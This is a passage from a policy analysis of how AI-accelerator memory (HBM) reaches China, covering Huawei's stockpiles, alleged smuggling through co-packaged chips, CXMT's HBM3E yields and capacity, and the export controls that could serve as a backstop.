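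In 2026, with memory scarce, a memory maker loses very little by refusing a customer, because another buyer will take the stacks, probably at a similar price. But memory prices have risen and crashed many times, and in a glut a company with idle production lines would be much more tempted to sell to an uncertified customer, or to accept a vague declaration from a certified one. A government that wants the condition to last would do well to write it into law while the shortage continues.

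Scarcity also increases the reward for cheating further down the supply chain. A packaging manager with access to working stacks can sell them for more when nobody can buy them legally. The shortage therefore makes the scrap count less reliable, even though it also makes the memory companies more willing to cooperate.

South Korea would be ambivalent about restricting sales of memory, which is central to its exports. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, so China could hurt both companies. China has retaliated over chips before. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States released the HBM rule, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

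Turning customers away could also hurt SK hynix and Samsung in the longer term, because each of those customers has a reason to fund a competitor, most likely CXMT. On commercial grounds alone, the two companies might prefer to sell to China and keep CXMT small.

A supply condition could be better for South Korea than the present export controls, though. South Korea could regain part of a large market by selling to Chinese customers of certified fabs, and it would have a stronger defence against Chinese complaints if the same rule applied to American buyers.

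Nvidia and the other large buyers would probably accept the condition if it did not delay their deliveries. They depend on the same three suppliers, and an accelerator can't ship without its memory, so even a short dispute over paperwork could hold up expensive products. The inspectorate would therefore face constant pressure to approve orders quickly and to treat small discrepancies as innocent mistakes.

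### Whether China would accept the condition

China has received no formal proposal, so its likely position has to be inferred from its interests. The main attraction would be access to foreign HBM, which it has largely lacked since the end of 2024. Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement relies on a similar bargain, in which only countries that accept certified oversight of frontier AI may import advanced chips. China wants to make its own accelerators, so imported memory might be a better offer than imported chips because it would support Huawei and SMIC instead of replacing them.

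China would have to concede a lot to meet this condition. Inspectors would enter SMIC's fabs and China's packaging plants, and Huawei, which keeps even the source of the 950PR's memory secret, would have to declare how many accelerators it planned to make. The condition would also give South Korean and American companies the power to stop Chinese production, a kind of dependence China has spent years trying to escape. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to fear that Washington would use a disputed stack count as an excuse to cut off supply.

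China would probably insist on changes. It might want the inspectorate, rather than the United States, to decide when deliveries stop, with a right of appeal and a guaranteed minimum supply in the meantime. It would almost certainly refuse to close CXMT's HBM lines. Other countries could reply that CXMT must then sell HBM only for certified accelerators too. If China agreed, the scheme would cover the most important supplier outside the three firms. Otherwise, China's uncertified fabs would still have a domestic source of memory.

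An agreement is therefore most plausible while China still badly needs foreign HBM. As CXMT's output grows, China has less reason to join for the sake of imported memory, or to stay for fear of being cut off.

Without Chinese agreement, the United States and South Korea could still require their own companies to sell memory only to makers of certified accelerators. In China, this condition would work much like the present export controls and create the same incentives to smuggle and to build a domestic industry. It would go further than those controls by also affecting uncertified fabs in third countries, as in the earlier example of Malaysia.

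## Stockpiled and smuggled memory since the controls

The third premise is that governments can make SK hynix, Samsung and Micron refuse certain customers, and that the memory stays with the customers who bought it. Huawei's experience since 2024 partly supports the first claim and contradicts the second. Its best chip of 2025 used South Korean memory, although SK hynix says it has sold Huawei nothing since 2020. Chinese companies had stockpiled most of that memory before the US rule took full effect, and some of it probably came from smugglers.

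### How Huawei built the Ascend 910C

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and in 2020 cut it off from chips made with American technology, after which TSMC stopped taking its orders, according to Fortune (2024). Huawei still got TSMC's logic dies. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The wafers held about 2.9 million dies, so each die cost roughly $170.

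An Ascend 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Each 910B needs four stacks of HBM and each 910C needs eight, so all of these chips together would need 11.6 million stacks. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks, so the stockpiles of dies and HBM were closely matched.

Physical samples are the best evidence for where the parts came from. The US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others obtained samples of the 910B and 910C, and Patel and colleagues report that every one contained TSMC dies. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that also found memory from Samsung or SK hynix. Teardowns can't show how the parts reached Huawei, and too few chips were sampled to estimate what share of the dies came from SMIC instead.

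In October 2024 the US Commerce Department asked TSMC whether it was making chips for Huawei. According to Li's *TSMC reports potential Huawei chip regulation breaches to US authorities*, TSMC twice notified American regulators of possible violations. TSMC had good reason to obey the rules, but it dealt only with its direct customer and apparently didn't know where the dies would end up. A memory maker that sells through distributors and chip designers is in the same position.

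### Thirteen million stacks

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also for SemiAnalysis, that Samsung alone sent 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to China, 7 million of them in the four weeks between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline. They put the total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million. Samsung had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers and instead sold the memory to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues credit these figures to SemiAnalysis's own data and don't show the calculation.

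Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks. The match is so exact that its total probably comes from SemiAnalysis and shouldn't count as a second estimate. What it adds is a calculation of how much was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that 80% of the stacks reached Huawei, and that 80% of Huawei's packages work. Converted into stacks, the calculation goes like this:

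| Step | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Bought by Chinese companies before the deadline | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025 | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs in the same period | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The number of remaining stacks is sensitive to the assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei got 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, 4.1 million would remain, almost 50% more.

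Patel and colleagues expected in September 2025 that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. At Huawei's 2025 rate of use, 2.8 million stacks would last about five months, though smuggled memory may have extended the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that the HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 in 2026.

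The stockpile also lost value as it aged. It was mostly HBM2E, which is too slow and has too little capacity per stack for the Ascend 950DT. Huawei had to keep making the 910C to use up the old memory.

### Why the controls took so long to matter

Huawei's production rose in the first year of the controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that even in 2026, about two-thirds of Ascend chips with HBM (510,000 of 750,000) use foreign memory, either stockpiled or smuggled.

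A control on a part that can be stored for years has little effect until buyers have used up what they bought beforehand. Patel and colleagues blame the US government and the press for signalling the HBM rule many months in advance, but the four-week grace period after the announcement apparently added the most to the stockpile. Applying the HBM provisions from the day of the announcement could have kept out as many as 7 million stacks, more than half the stockpile. The effect would have been smaller if buyers had expected the rule to apply immediately and ordered earlier.

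Buyers would probably have much more warning of a backstop to a foundry mandate, because governments would first have to negotiate the mandate, perhaps for years and partly in public. A country that expected to keep an uncertified fab could spend that time buying memory legally. Governments could limit this by capping each customer's purchases at its past average during the negotiations, and by requiring companies to declare their stocks when the rule began. Without these declarations, the inspectorate's monthly accounts would leave out the stacks that customers already had.

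Buying so much memory so quickly would be harder in 2026 than it was in 2024, when Samsung had HBM that Western customers didn't want. A stockpiler today would have to outbid Nvidia. But a glut could return before any agreement took effect.

### Smuggling since the deadline

HBM has kept reaching China since the deadline, partly through the gap for co-packaged chips described earlier. The US rule classifies a finished package by its processor, however valuable the memory inside. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues alleged that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, and Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design firm, were using this gap to get Samsung's HBM2E into China.

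Faraday denied breaking export rules or having ties to Huawei. Its president told a Taiwanese newspaper that nobody could recover the memory from such a package, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* (2026). By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed they had stopped this particular flow by exposing it.

CoAsia's revenue fits that timing. It was NT$28.2 billion in 2024 and NT$35.4 billion in the twelve months to March 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Corp. (TPEX:8096)* (2025). Revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was therefore NT$7.2 billion (about $220 million) higher than in the first quarter of 2024. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was NT$34.7 billion, according to Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Corp. (TPEX:8096)* (2026), so the other three quarters combined were slightly lower than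 a year earlier. But revenue figures don't show what CoAsia sold or to whom, and a rush of ordinary orders would produce the same pattern.

A second wave of allegations came in November 2026, with The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. Its reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. A broker told them that a unit of HBM3E now cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The South Korean journalist 서 (2026) points out in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* that an accelerator usually needs six to eight units, so its memory alone would cost $24,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI puts the price of a complete Nvidia B300, including its eight stacks of HBM3E, at roughly $40,000.

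Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This moves much of the cost and legal risk from Huawei to its customers. It also replaces one large buyer with many smaller ones, whose purchases are harder to notice.

Stan reports that Samsung and SK hynix both said they comply with export rules. None of the accounts of the investigation accuses either company of knowingly selling to smugglers. If that is right, the controls restrain the memory makers, and the smuggling starts with the companies that buy from them.

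The evidence for this second wave is thinner than the amount of news coverage suggests, because the other articles mostly repeat The Information's report. TechRadar notes that the report relies largely on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, writes that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. Smuggling would explain Huawei's silence, but so would a wish to protect a Chinese supplier from sanctions.

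### Estimating the volume

Epoch AI made the only detailed estimate of smuggled volume among these sources, from the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. It treats any revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled HBM:

smuggled memory (GB) = (actual revenue − normal revenue) / price per GB

Epoch AI assumes that the memory sells for $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of it goes to Huawei. As a rough example, CoAsia's extra $220 million in the first quarter of 2025 would be about 15 million GB at that price, or 900,000 stacks of 16 GB. If Huawei got 80% of those stacks and 80% of its packages worked, it could make about 73,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is about twice as high, presumably because it also counts Faraday and uses a different baseline. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates enough smuggled memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with four stacks each, or 320,000 stacks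 in finished chips.

Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and asks readers to treat it as a scenario. The method assumes that the allegations against the two companies are true and that all their unusual revenue came from HBM. The result also depends heavily on the price. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the "several hundred dollars" that the broker remembered from 2025. At $4,000, the same stack costs $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors were charging close to that in 2026, their extra revenue would correspond to less than a tenth as much memory. But if brokers further along the chain take most of the markup, the original estimate could still be about right.

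The estimate may also be too low. It can't include smugglers who buy through other companies, and The Information's sources describe a trade with many new entrants. One man who had been ordering memory from South Korea said that several competitors now used the same route.

Smuggling looks small beside the earlier legal purchases, even if Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is several times too low. The 320,000 stacks would hold about 7.7 million GB. The 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly shipped in December 2024 held about 112 million GB, nearly 15 times as much.

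### What a price of $4,000 means

A roughly tenfold rise in price suggests that the control is working, since Chinese buyers would not pay $4,000 for something they could easily get. Other evidence supports this. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its HBM restrictions, and Patel and colleagues think it significant that the officials did not also ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Huawei also put effort into designing a chip, the 950PR, that probably uses no HBM.

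But HBM became scarcer and more expensive everywhere in 2026, so the controls can't have caused the whole increase. The gap between the price in China and Nvidia's contract price would measure the controls' effect better, but none of the reports gives it.

The continuing trade suggests that memory is still getting past the control. Huawei's reported plans for the 960DT are the strongest sign, since a company would be unlikely to design its flagship around foreign memory if it expected to lose the supply. High prices also attract smugglers, and some seem hard to deter. One broker in his twenties said he was serving his country and didn't think of himself as a smuggler. But the man with the crowded route expected South Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement, and he planned to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027.

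These two readings are compatible, and which matters more depends on the size of the project. A cluster at the draft treaty's monitoring threshold needs only about 128 stacks, which would cost roughly $500,000 at $4,000 each. A government or a large company could easily afford that. A million accelerators with eight stacks each would need $32 billion of memory at the same price, and nothing in the reports suggests that smugglers could find 8 million stacks. The controls probably limit the size of a fleet once the stockpile is gone, but they don't prevent small clusters.

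The price could also serve as a warning. If it fell sharply in China while the rest of the world was still short of memory, either smuggling or Chinese production would have to be growing quickly.

### What governments have done

Much of the official action has concerned logic dies and finished chips. After TSMC's dies were found in Huawei's products, the US investigated TSMC and ordered it to stop sending AI chips to China, according to 서. In April 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) cited a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That figure is consistent with the $500 million of wafers, since US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. The January 2025 rule that makes foundries presume an advanced chip is for AI should also make another such case less likely.

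In May 2025 the United States warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips without a licence would violate its export rules. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list that June (TrendForce, *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List*, 2025). A year later, two US senators urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026).

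The November 2026 rule on remote access does not change the trade in separate HBM stacks. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step against export control loopholes.

Even without a new rule, the TSMC case may give Samsung and SK hynix a reason to check their distributors' customers more carefully. They could face the same kind of investigation if their HBM keeps turning up in Huawei's accelerators.

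### Changes that would narrow the flow

The United States may not need a new law to close the co-packaging gap. The exemption applies only if the package's dominant function is processing, and TechRadar argues that this is hard to claim when almost all of a package's value is in its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security could say so in guidance and list warning signs for memory makers and packagers to look for. AI Frontiers urged the bureau to issue such guidance in February 2026, when the gap seemed to be under control.

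A minimum ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth would be a better test than value alone, because memory costs far more than the logic dies even in genuine accelerators, and a rule based on cost would catch those too. Even Nvidia's H20, which has unusually little arithmetic for its bandwidth, can do 37 operations at 16-bit precision for each byte it moves. A minimum of 10 would allow the H20 but catch a package with fast memory and a very weak processor. Smugglers could respond by using better processors, but this would raise their cost for every stack they moved.

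The accounting rules could also cover memory packaged outside China. License Exception HBM requires exporters to account for memory that they send to China for packaging, but companies can assemble packages elsewhere and then ship them to China. If designers had to show who bought their finished chips before they could order more HBM, a company with large memory orders and no real customers would be easy to spot. The rule would need South Korea's help because most of the memory comes from there. Patel and colleagues also consider cooperation with South Korea critical to enforcement.

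Serial numbers could help investigators trace memory that has already been diverted. If newer HBM still includes the identity record defined in JEDEC's older standard, an investigator with a Huawei accelerator could try to read the serial numbers of its memory stacks and ask the manufacturer who bought them. A few teardowns might then identify the distributor or designer responsible for a whole shipment, if the memory makers and their distributors had recorded where each stack went.

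## Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory

The second premise, that only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron can supply enough HBM, was almost true in mid-2026. In the second quarter, SK hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Allowing for rounding, that leaves no visible share for anyone else. Since then, CXMT has begun to make HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's B300, but most of its output doesn't work yet. How long the premise stays true depends on how fast CXMT's yield improves and how much factory space it gives to HBM.

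### From HBM2 to HBM3E

The entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei launched CXMT in 2016. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) traces CXMT's technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents and hired a senior Qimonda engineer and people from American, South Korean and Taiwanese companies. It made its first annual profit in 2025.

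CXMT's earliest known HBM was HBM2, which has less than a third of HBM3's bandwidth. AleksandarK reported in *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips* that HBM2 production was under way around the end of 2024. By October 2025, CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027.

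In *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, Mujtaba relayed a ZDNet Korea report that CXMT had delayed mass production of HBM3 from the first half of 2026 to the second. The company had ordered only enough supplies for a sample run, and one industry source thought mass production within the year was unlikely. In June, Wang and colleagues saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3 because its customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

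HBM3E then arrived ahead of the 2025 schedule. On 31 August 2026, Yim of Reuters relayed a report by The Information that CXMT was making it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, meaning production that starts before the manufacturer has shown that the process is ready. Two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory with their processors.

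On 28 October Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, even though only 20–30% of its output was usable. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and another with changes meant to raise the yield. One source said that in tests the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. If that applies to bandwidth, each stack provides closer to 0.8 TB/s than 1.2 TB/s. Huawei's Ascend 950DT needs 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks, so it would need either better memory or memory made specially for it. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design that doesn't follow the industry standard.

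The most recent figures come from two banks. Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that CXMT had started mass production of HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%, according to *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026). Two days earlier, Nomura had put the yield after final testing at about 25%. The banks may be measuring at different stages of production, since yield is always higher before the final tests.

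### Conflicting reports of production

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because "production" can mean anything from a few trial wafers to millions of stacks. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) reported in late October that CXMT had begun shipping HBM3E, but put the start of mass production at the end of the year. The two versions it describes as shipping are probably the samples that Reuters' sources mentioned. Downing's statement on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume therefore contradicts neither report.

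Morgan Stanley's report is harder to reconcile with Downing's because it dates mass production to the same month. A bank may use "mass production" to mean the first paid orders, however small. Neither CXMT nor its customers had confirmed even the trial production when The Investor covered it in September, and a Counterpoint analyst told the paper that CXMT's HBM was "unproven at scale".

One estimate, from Epoch AI, conflicts with this timeline. Epoch AI calculates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply HBM for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, or nearly a million working stacks. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so the stacks in 2026's chips must come from wafers started by about July. At that point CXMT was still struggling to make HBM3 reliably. The estimate can be right only if CXMT was already making some other kind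 of HBM in quantity, most likely the custom memory for Huawei. This is possible, since Huawei does not name its supplier, but 240,000 looks more like an upper limit than a midpoint.

### Why HBM is hard to make

An HBM stack begins as DRAM wafers. The leading memory makers print the finest patterns on their newest wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chinese companies cannot buy EUV machines, so CXMT has to use light of a longer wavelength and print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can misalign the patterns.

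The lack of EUV has not yet stopped CXMT. TechInsights found its current 16-nanometre process, G4, in a memory module on sale around the start of 2025. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* put CXMT three years behind the three leaders at that point. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT could in theory develop its next process, G5, without EUV too, because Micron managed the equivalent step that way. They expect design and manufacturing to get harder, especially for HBM dies.

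Machines then make vertical connections in the wafers by etching thousands of narrow holes into the silicon, lining them and filling them with copper. HardverFokusz.hu reports about 3,000 holes per layer for CXMT's HBM3E, or 24,000 in a stack of eight layers. To expose the other end of the connections, the manufacturer glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. Silicon that thin warps and cracks easily.

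The manufacturer cuts the wafers into dies and stacks the dies on a base die. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had passed its base-die technology to contract manufacturers, including Nexchip, another company backed by Hefei. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next, and two bonding methods are common. In one, the manufacturer melts the solder throughout the stack at once and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. In the other, it presses and heats each die in turn, with an insulating film between the layers. It isn't clear which method CXMT uses.

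Memory makers test dies both before and after stacking. One bad die in a stack can ruin all the good ones around it, because nobody can take a finished stack apart to replace a layer. Makers therefore test every die on the wafer and stack only those that pass. They test again after stacking because the grinding, cutting and heating that follow the first test can each break a good die.

### How the yields multiply

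The overall yield is the product of the yields at the two main stages:

overall yield = share of dies that pass on the wafer × share of stacks that work

HardverFokusz.hu puts CXMT's yield at 30% for wafers and 70% for stacking, for a combined yield of 21%. Out of 1,000 dies, 300 pass the test before stacking. They make 37 stacks of eight, and 26 of those work. Without that test, a stack would work only if all eight dies were good, which would happen about once in 15,000 stacks.

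The split reported by HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian hardware site, is less certain than the total, which falls within the range that Reuters reported. Wang and colleagues had modelled a very similar split in June for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, with 35% and 70%, or about 25% overall. The two splits may well have a common origin.

The wafer figure is low for a company that makes ordinary memory well. Reports cited by TrendForce put CXMT's yield at about 80% for DDR5 and 90% for the older DDR4. Die size probably explains much of the gap. If defects land at random, the share of good dies falls exponentially with die area. HBM3 dies are three to four times the size of phone-memory dies, and if the ratio to DDR5 is similar, size alone would lower CXMT's yield from 80% to between 51% (0.8³) and 41% (0.8⁴). The vertical connections and stricter performance requirements could account for the rest.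 This is only a rough estimate, because DRAM makers can rescue many faulty dies by switching in spare cells.

Taller stacks are even harder to make. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70% yield over eight layers implies 95.6% per layer. At that rate, twelve layers would yield 59%, and the overall yield would drop from 21% to 18%. Wang and colleagues expect a larger drop, since heat and warping build up as the stack grows. Even the leading companies crack dies when they build twelve-layer HBM4.

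SK hynix gets a yield of around 70% on its HBM3E, according to Reuters' sources. From 1,000 dies, SK hynix would get about 87 working stacks and CXMT about 26, so CXMT's wafer cost per working stack is more than three times as high. One of the sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents. SK hynix started mass-producing HBM3E in 2024 and has since moved on to HBM4. Estimates of CXMT's lag range from two years, counting only from the start of HBM3E production, to three to five years, a figure The Investor quotes from The Information.

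CXMT's yield will probably rise. Its DDR5 yield was 50% when production began. Samsung and SK hynix started HBM3E at yields of only 10–20% in 2024, according to a Chinese news site that 장 cites, although neither company publishes its yields. By that comparison, CXMT has made a respectable start. Some people in the Chinese industry expect CXMT's yield to reach 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027. That seems too fast, because CXMT would have to make in about half a year an improvement that took its competitors up to two years with better machines.

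### How many wafers CXMT gives to HBM

HBM output depends as much on the number of wafers as on the yield. The table shows Wang and colleagues' estimates of how many wafers CXMT can start each month, in total and for HBM. The last two columns convert the HBM wafers into working stacks, assuming 500 dies per wafer and eight layers per stack. The first of these columns uses CXMT's reported yield of 21%, and the second uses SK hynix's 70%.

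| End of year | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM wafers a month | HBM share | Stacks a month at 21% | Stacks a month at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 66,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 390,000 | 1.3 million |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 720,000 | 2.4 million |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 1.3 million | 4.4 million |

Raising the yield to 70% on the wafers planned for the end of 2026 would produce as many stacks as expanding to 100,000 wafers at the present yield. If CXMT manages both, its output will grow more than tenfold in two years. Even with no improvement in yield, at the end-2028 rate it would make almost 16 million stacks a year, more than the 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese companies bought before the US controls. The second premise would be hard to defend by then, but it holds up much better now. At the end-2026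 rate, CXMT would need about a year and a half to make the 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China in four weeks of December 2024.

The wafer estimates for 2027 and 2028 depend on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the Chinese government will push CXMT to give more wafers to HBM, because the country's AI chip designers need it. CXMT has good commercial reasons to make as little HBM as it can. Ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins, and a wafer of it delivers more than three times as many bits. DDR and LPDDR brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025. If memory prices fell, the government would not have to push as hard, since CXMT would give up less profit by making HBM.

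Packaging could also limit output. In October 2025, DIGITIMES reported that a new CXMT packaging plant in Shanghai would open by the end of that year. 장 reports that the opening of CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of 2026. If this is the same plant, it will open a year later than DIGITIMES reported.

Forecasts for 2030 are much rougher. Epoch AI extends the trend in HBM's share of CXMT's wafers to 26% in 2029 and 32% in 2030. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, so Epoch AI concludes that HBM wafers could increase tenfold from the end of 2026, to around 300,000 a month. This looks optimistic beside Wang and colleagues' figures, in which CXMT adds 70,000 to 85,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year. To triple its capacity by the end of 2030, CXMT would have to add about 275,000 in both 2029 and 2030. If it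 added 80,000 a year instead, with the same 32% share, it would make about 210,000 HBM wafers a month, a sevenfold increase and still an enormous supply from outside the three established firms.

### Other Chinese makers

Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese HBM output to 2028 include only one company besides CXMT, the Wuhan chipmaker XMC. Epoch AI puts XMC's output at a tenth of CXMT's, or about 3,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and assumes that all of it goes to Huawei.

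Two smaller DRAM makers, JHICC and Swaysure, may also have significant HBM capacity by 2030. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by then, well above what CXMT alone would have. Epoch AI also considers a deliberately generous case in which China makes 2 million wafers a month and 30% go to HBM. The resulting 600,000 HBM wafers a month would be six times Wang and colleagues' figure for CXMT in 2028.

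YMTC, also in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which stores data permanently but is too slow to replace DRAM. It matters to HBM because it has long experience bonding wafers together, which may become more useful as stacks get taller. Nothing so far indicates that YMTC is producing HBM.

China's packaging companies can carry out part of HBM production but cannot make the memory. At a Shanghai trade fair in 2026, JCET showed an HBM3E packaging design with a bandwidth of 960 GB/s per stack, but JCET has no DRAM plant and depends on others to manufacture the product. Tongfu has worked with CXMT for some time. Two more packaging firms, Peyton and Xinfeng, are next to CXMT's plant in Hefei, and Xinfeng gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. An inspectorate estimating China's HBM output from outside might learn more from these companies' accounts than from CXMT's, where HBM barely appears.

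### The foreign machines behind Chinese HBM

Most of the machines that turn DRAM wafers into stacks come from the United States, Japan and Europe. Epoch AI lists them with their export-control status:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Lining the holes and filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
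| Holding wafers on carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group, DISCO | No |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic, Plasma-Therm | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Epoch AI compiled the list for hybrid bonding. Today's HBM is bonded with solder, which requires different bonding machines, but both methods share the steps in the table.

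The controls are thus strictest on making the wafers and loosest on stacking them, which matches CXMT's yields of about 30% for wafers and 70% for stacking. The controls may not have caused the low wafer yield, because HBM dies are difficult for any newcomer to make. But the yields suggest that CXMT has most to gain from better wafers. Perfect stacking would raise its overall yield only from 21% to 30%, while wafers as good as its DDR5 would raise it to 56%.

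Past controls on wafer tools slowed CXMT but did not stop its progress. The United States set a limit at 18 nanometres for DRAM, and CXMT responded by making memory at 18.5 nanometres in a new Hefei plant, according to AleksandarK in *CXMT Starts 18.5 nm DRAM Production*. CXMT has since reached 16 nanometres and raised its DDR5 yield to around 80%, but it is still about three years behind the leaders.

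Stricter limits on lithography machines would now do little to cut HBM output directly. CXMT already has enough machines to make about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month, and the 100,000 HBM wafers expected in 2028 would use less than a third of that capacity. A shortage of new machines would force the company to choose between HBM and memory for phones and computers, and the government could make that choice for it. The lack of EUV would matter more for HBM4 and its successors, which need denser and more efficient dies.

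Controls on the stacking steps would be better targeted, because ordinary DRAM does not need copper-filled holes or thinned dies stacked eight high. Suppose that from the end of 2026 CXMT could get no more stacking equipment, foreign or Chinese, and stayed at 30,000 HBM wafers a month. At its present yield, it would make 390,000 stacks a month in 2028 instead of 1.3 million, a reduction of 70%. But it would still make 1.3 million a month if its engineers raised the yield to 70%, which a freeze on equipment would not stop them from doing.

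The freeze would not stop all sales. Japan would have to agree to block sales by DISCO, Tokyo Electron and Tokyo Seimitsu, Germany those by SUSS MicroTec, and Austria those by EV Group. These companies sell the same machines to makers of many other kinds of chips, so a Chinese buyer could order them for a permitted use and then divert them to HBM. Chinese firms would also stockpile machines before the rule took effect, as they did with HBM in 2024. China is also developing replacements. Naura introduced a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, Hwatsing makes polishing equipment, and state investors have taken control of Wenyi, which makes machines for moulding chip packages.

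With Japanese and European help, tighter controls could plausibly delay Chinese output of millions of stacks a month by a few years. They are unlikely to end the limited production that has already begun, although a ban on spare parts and servicing might reduce it. The controls would work best as a backstop if imposed before CXMT installs the equipment for its next 70,000 wafers a month of HBM capacity.

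### Whether the HBM controls speed up Chinese supply

Critics of the HBM controls can argue that the controls create a competitor that would make a backstop useless. CXMT's decision to start production with a yield as low as 20% is good evidence for this. Reuters' sources said CXMT went ahead because Chinese AI chip designers couldn't get enough memory. In an open market, few customers would want a stack that costs more than SK hynix's and is a generation behind in performance. Wang and colleagues believe Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it.

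The controls therefore bring CXMT customers it could not have won on merit. Those customers pay for its early failures and test its memory in real accelerators, which helps CXMT learn what to fix. The controls also strengthen the political case for HBM within China. DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that US restrictions had increased the strategic importance of CXMT's progress, and without such political pressure the company is unlikely to devote 100,000 wafers a month to a less profitable product.

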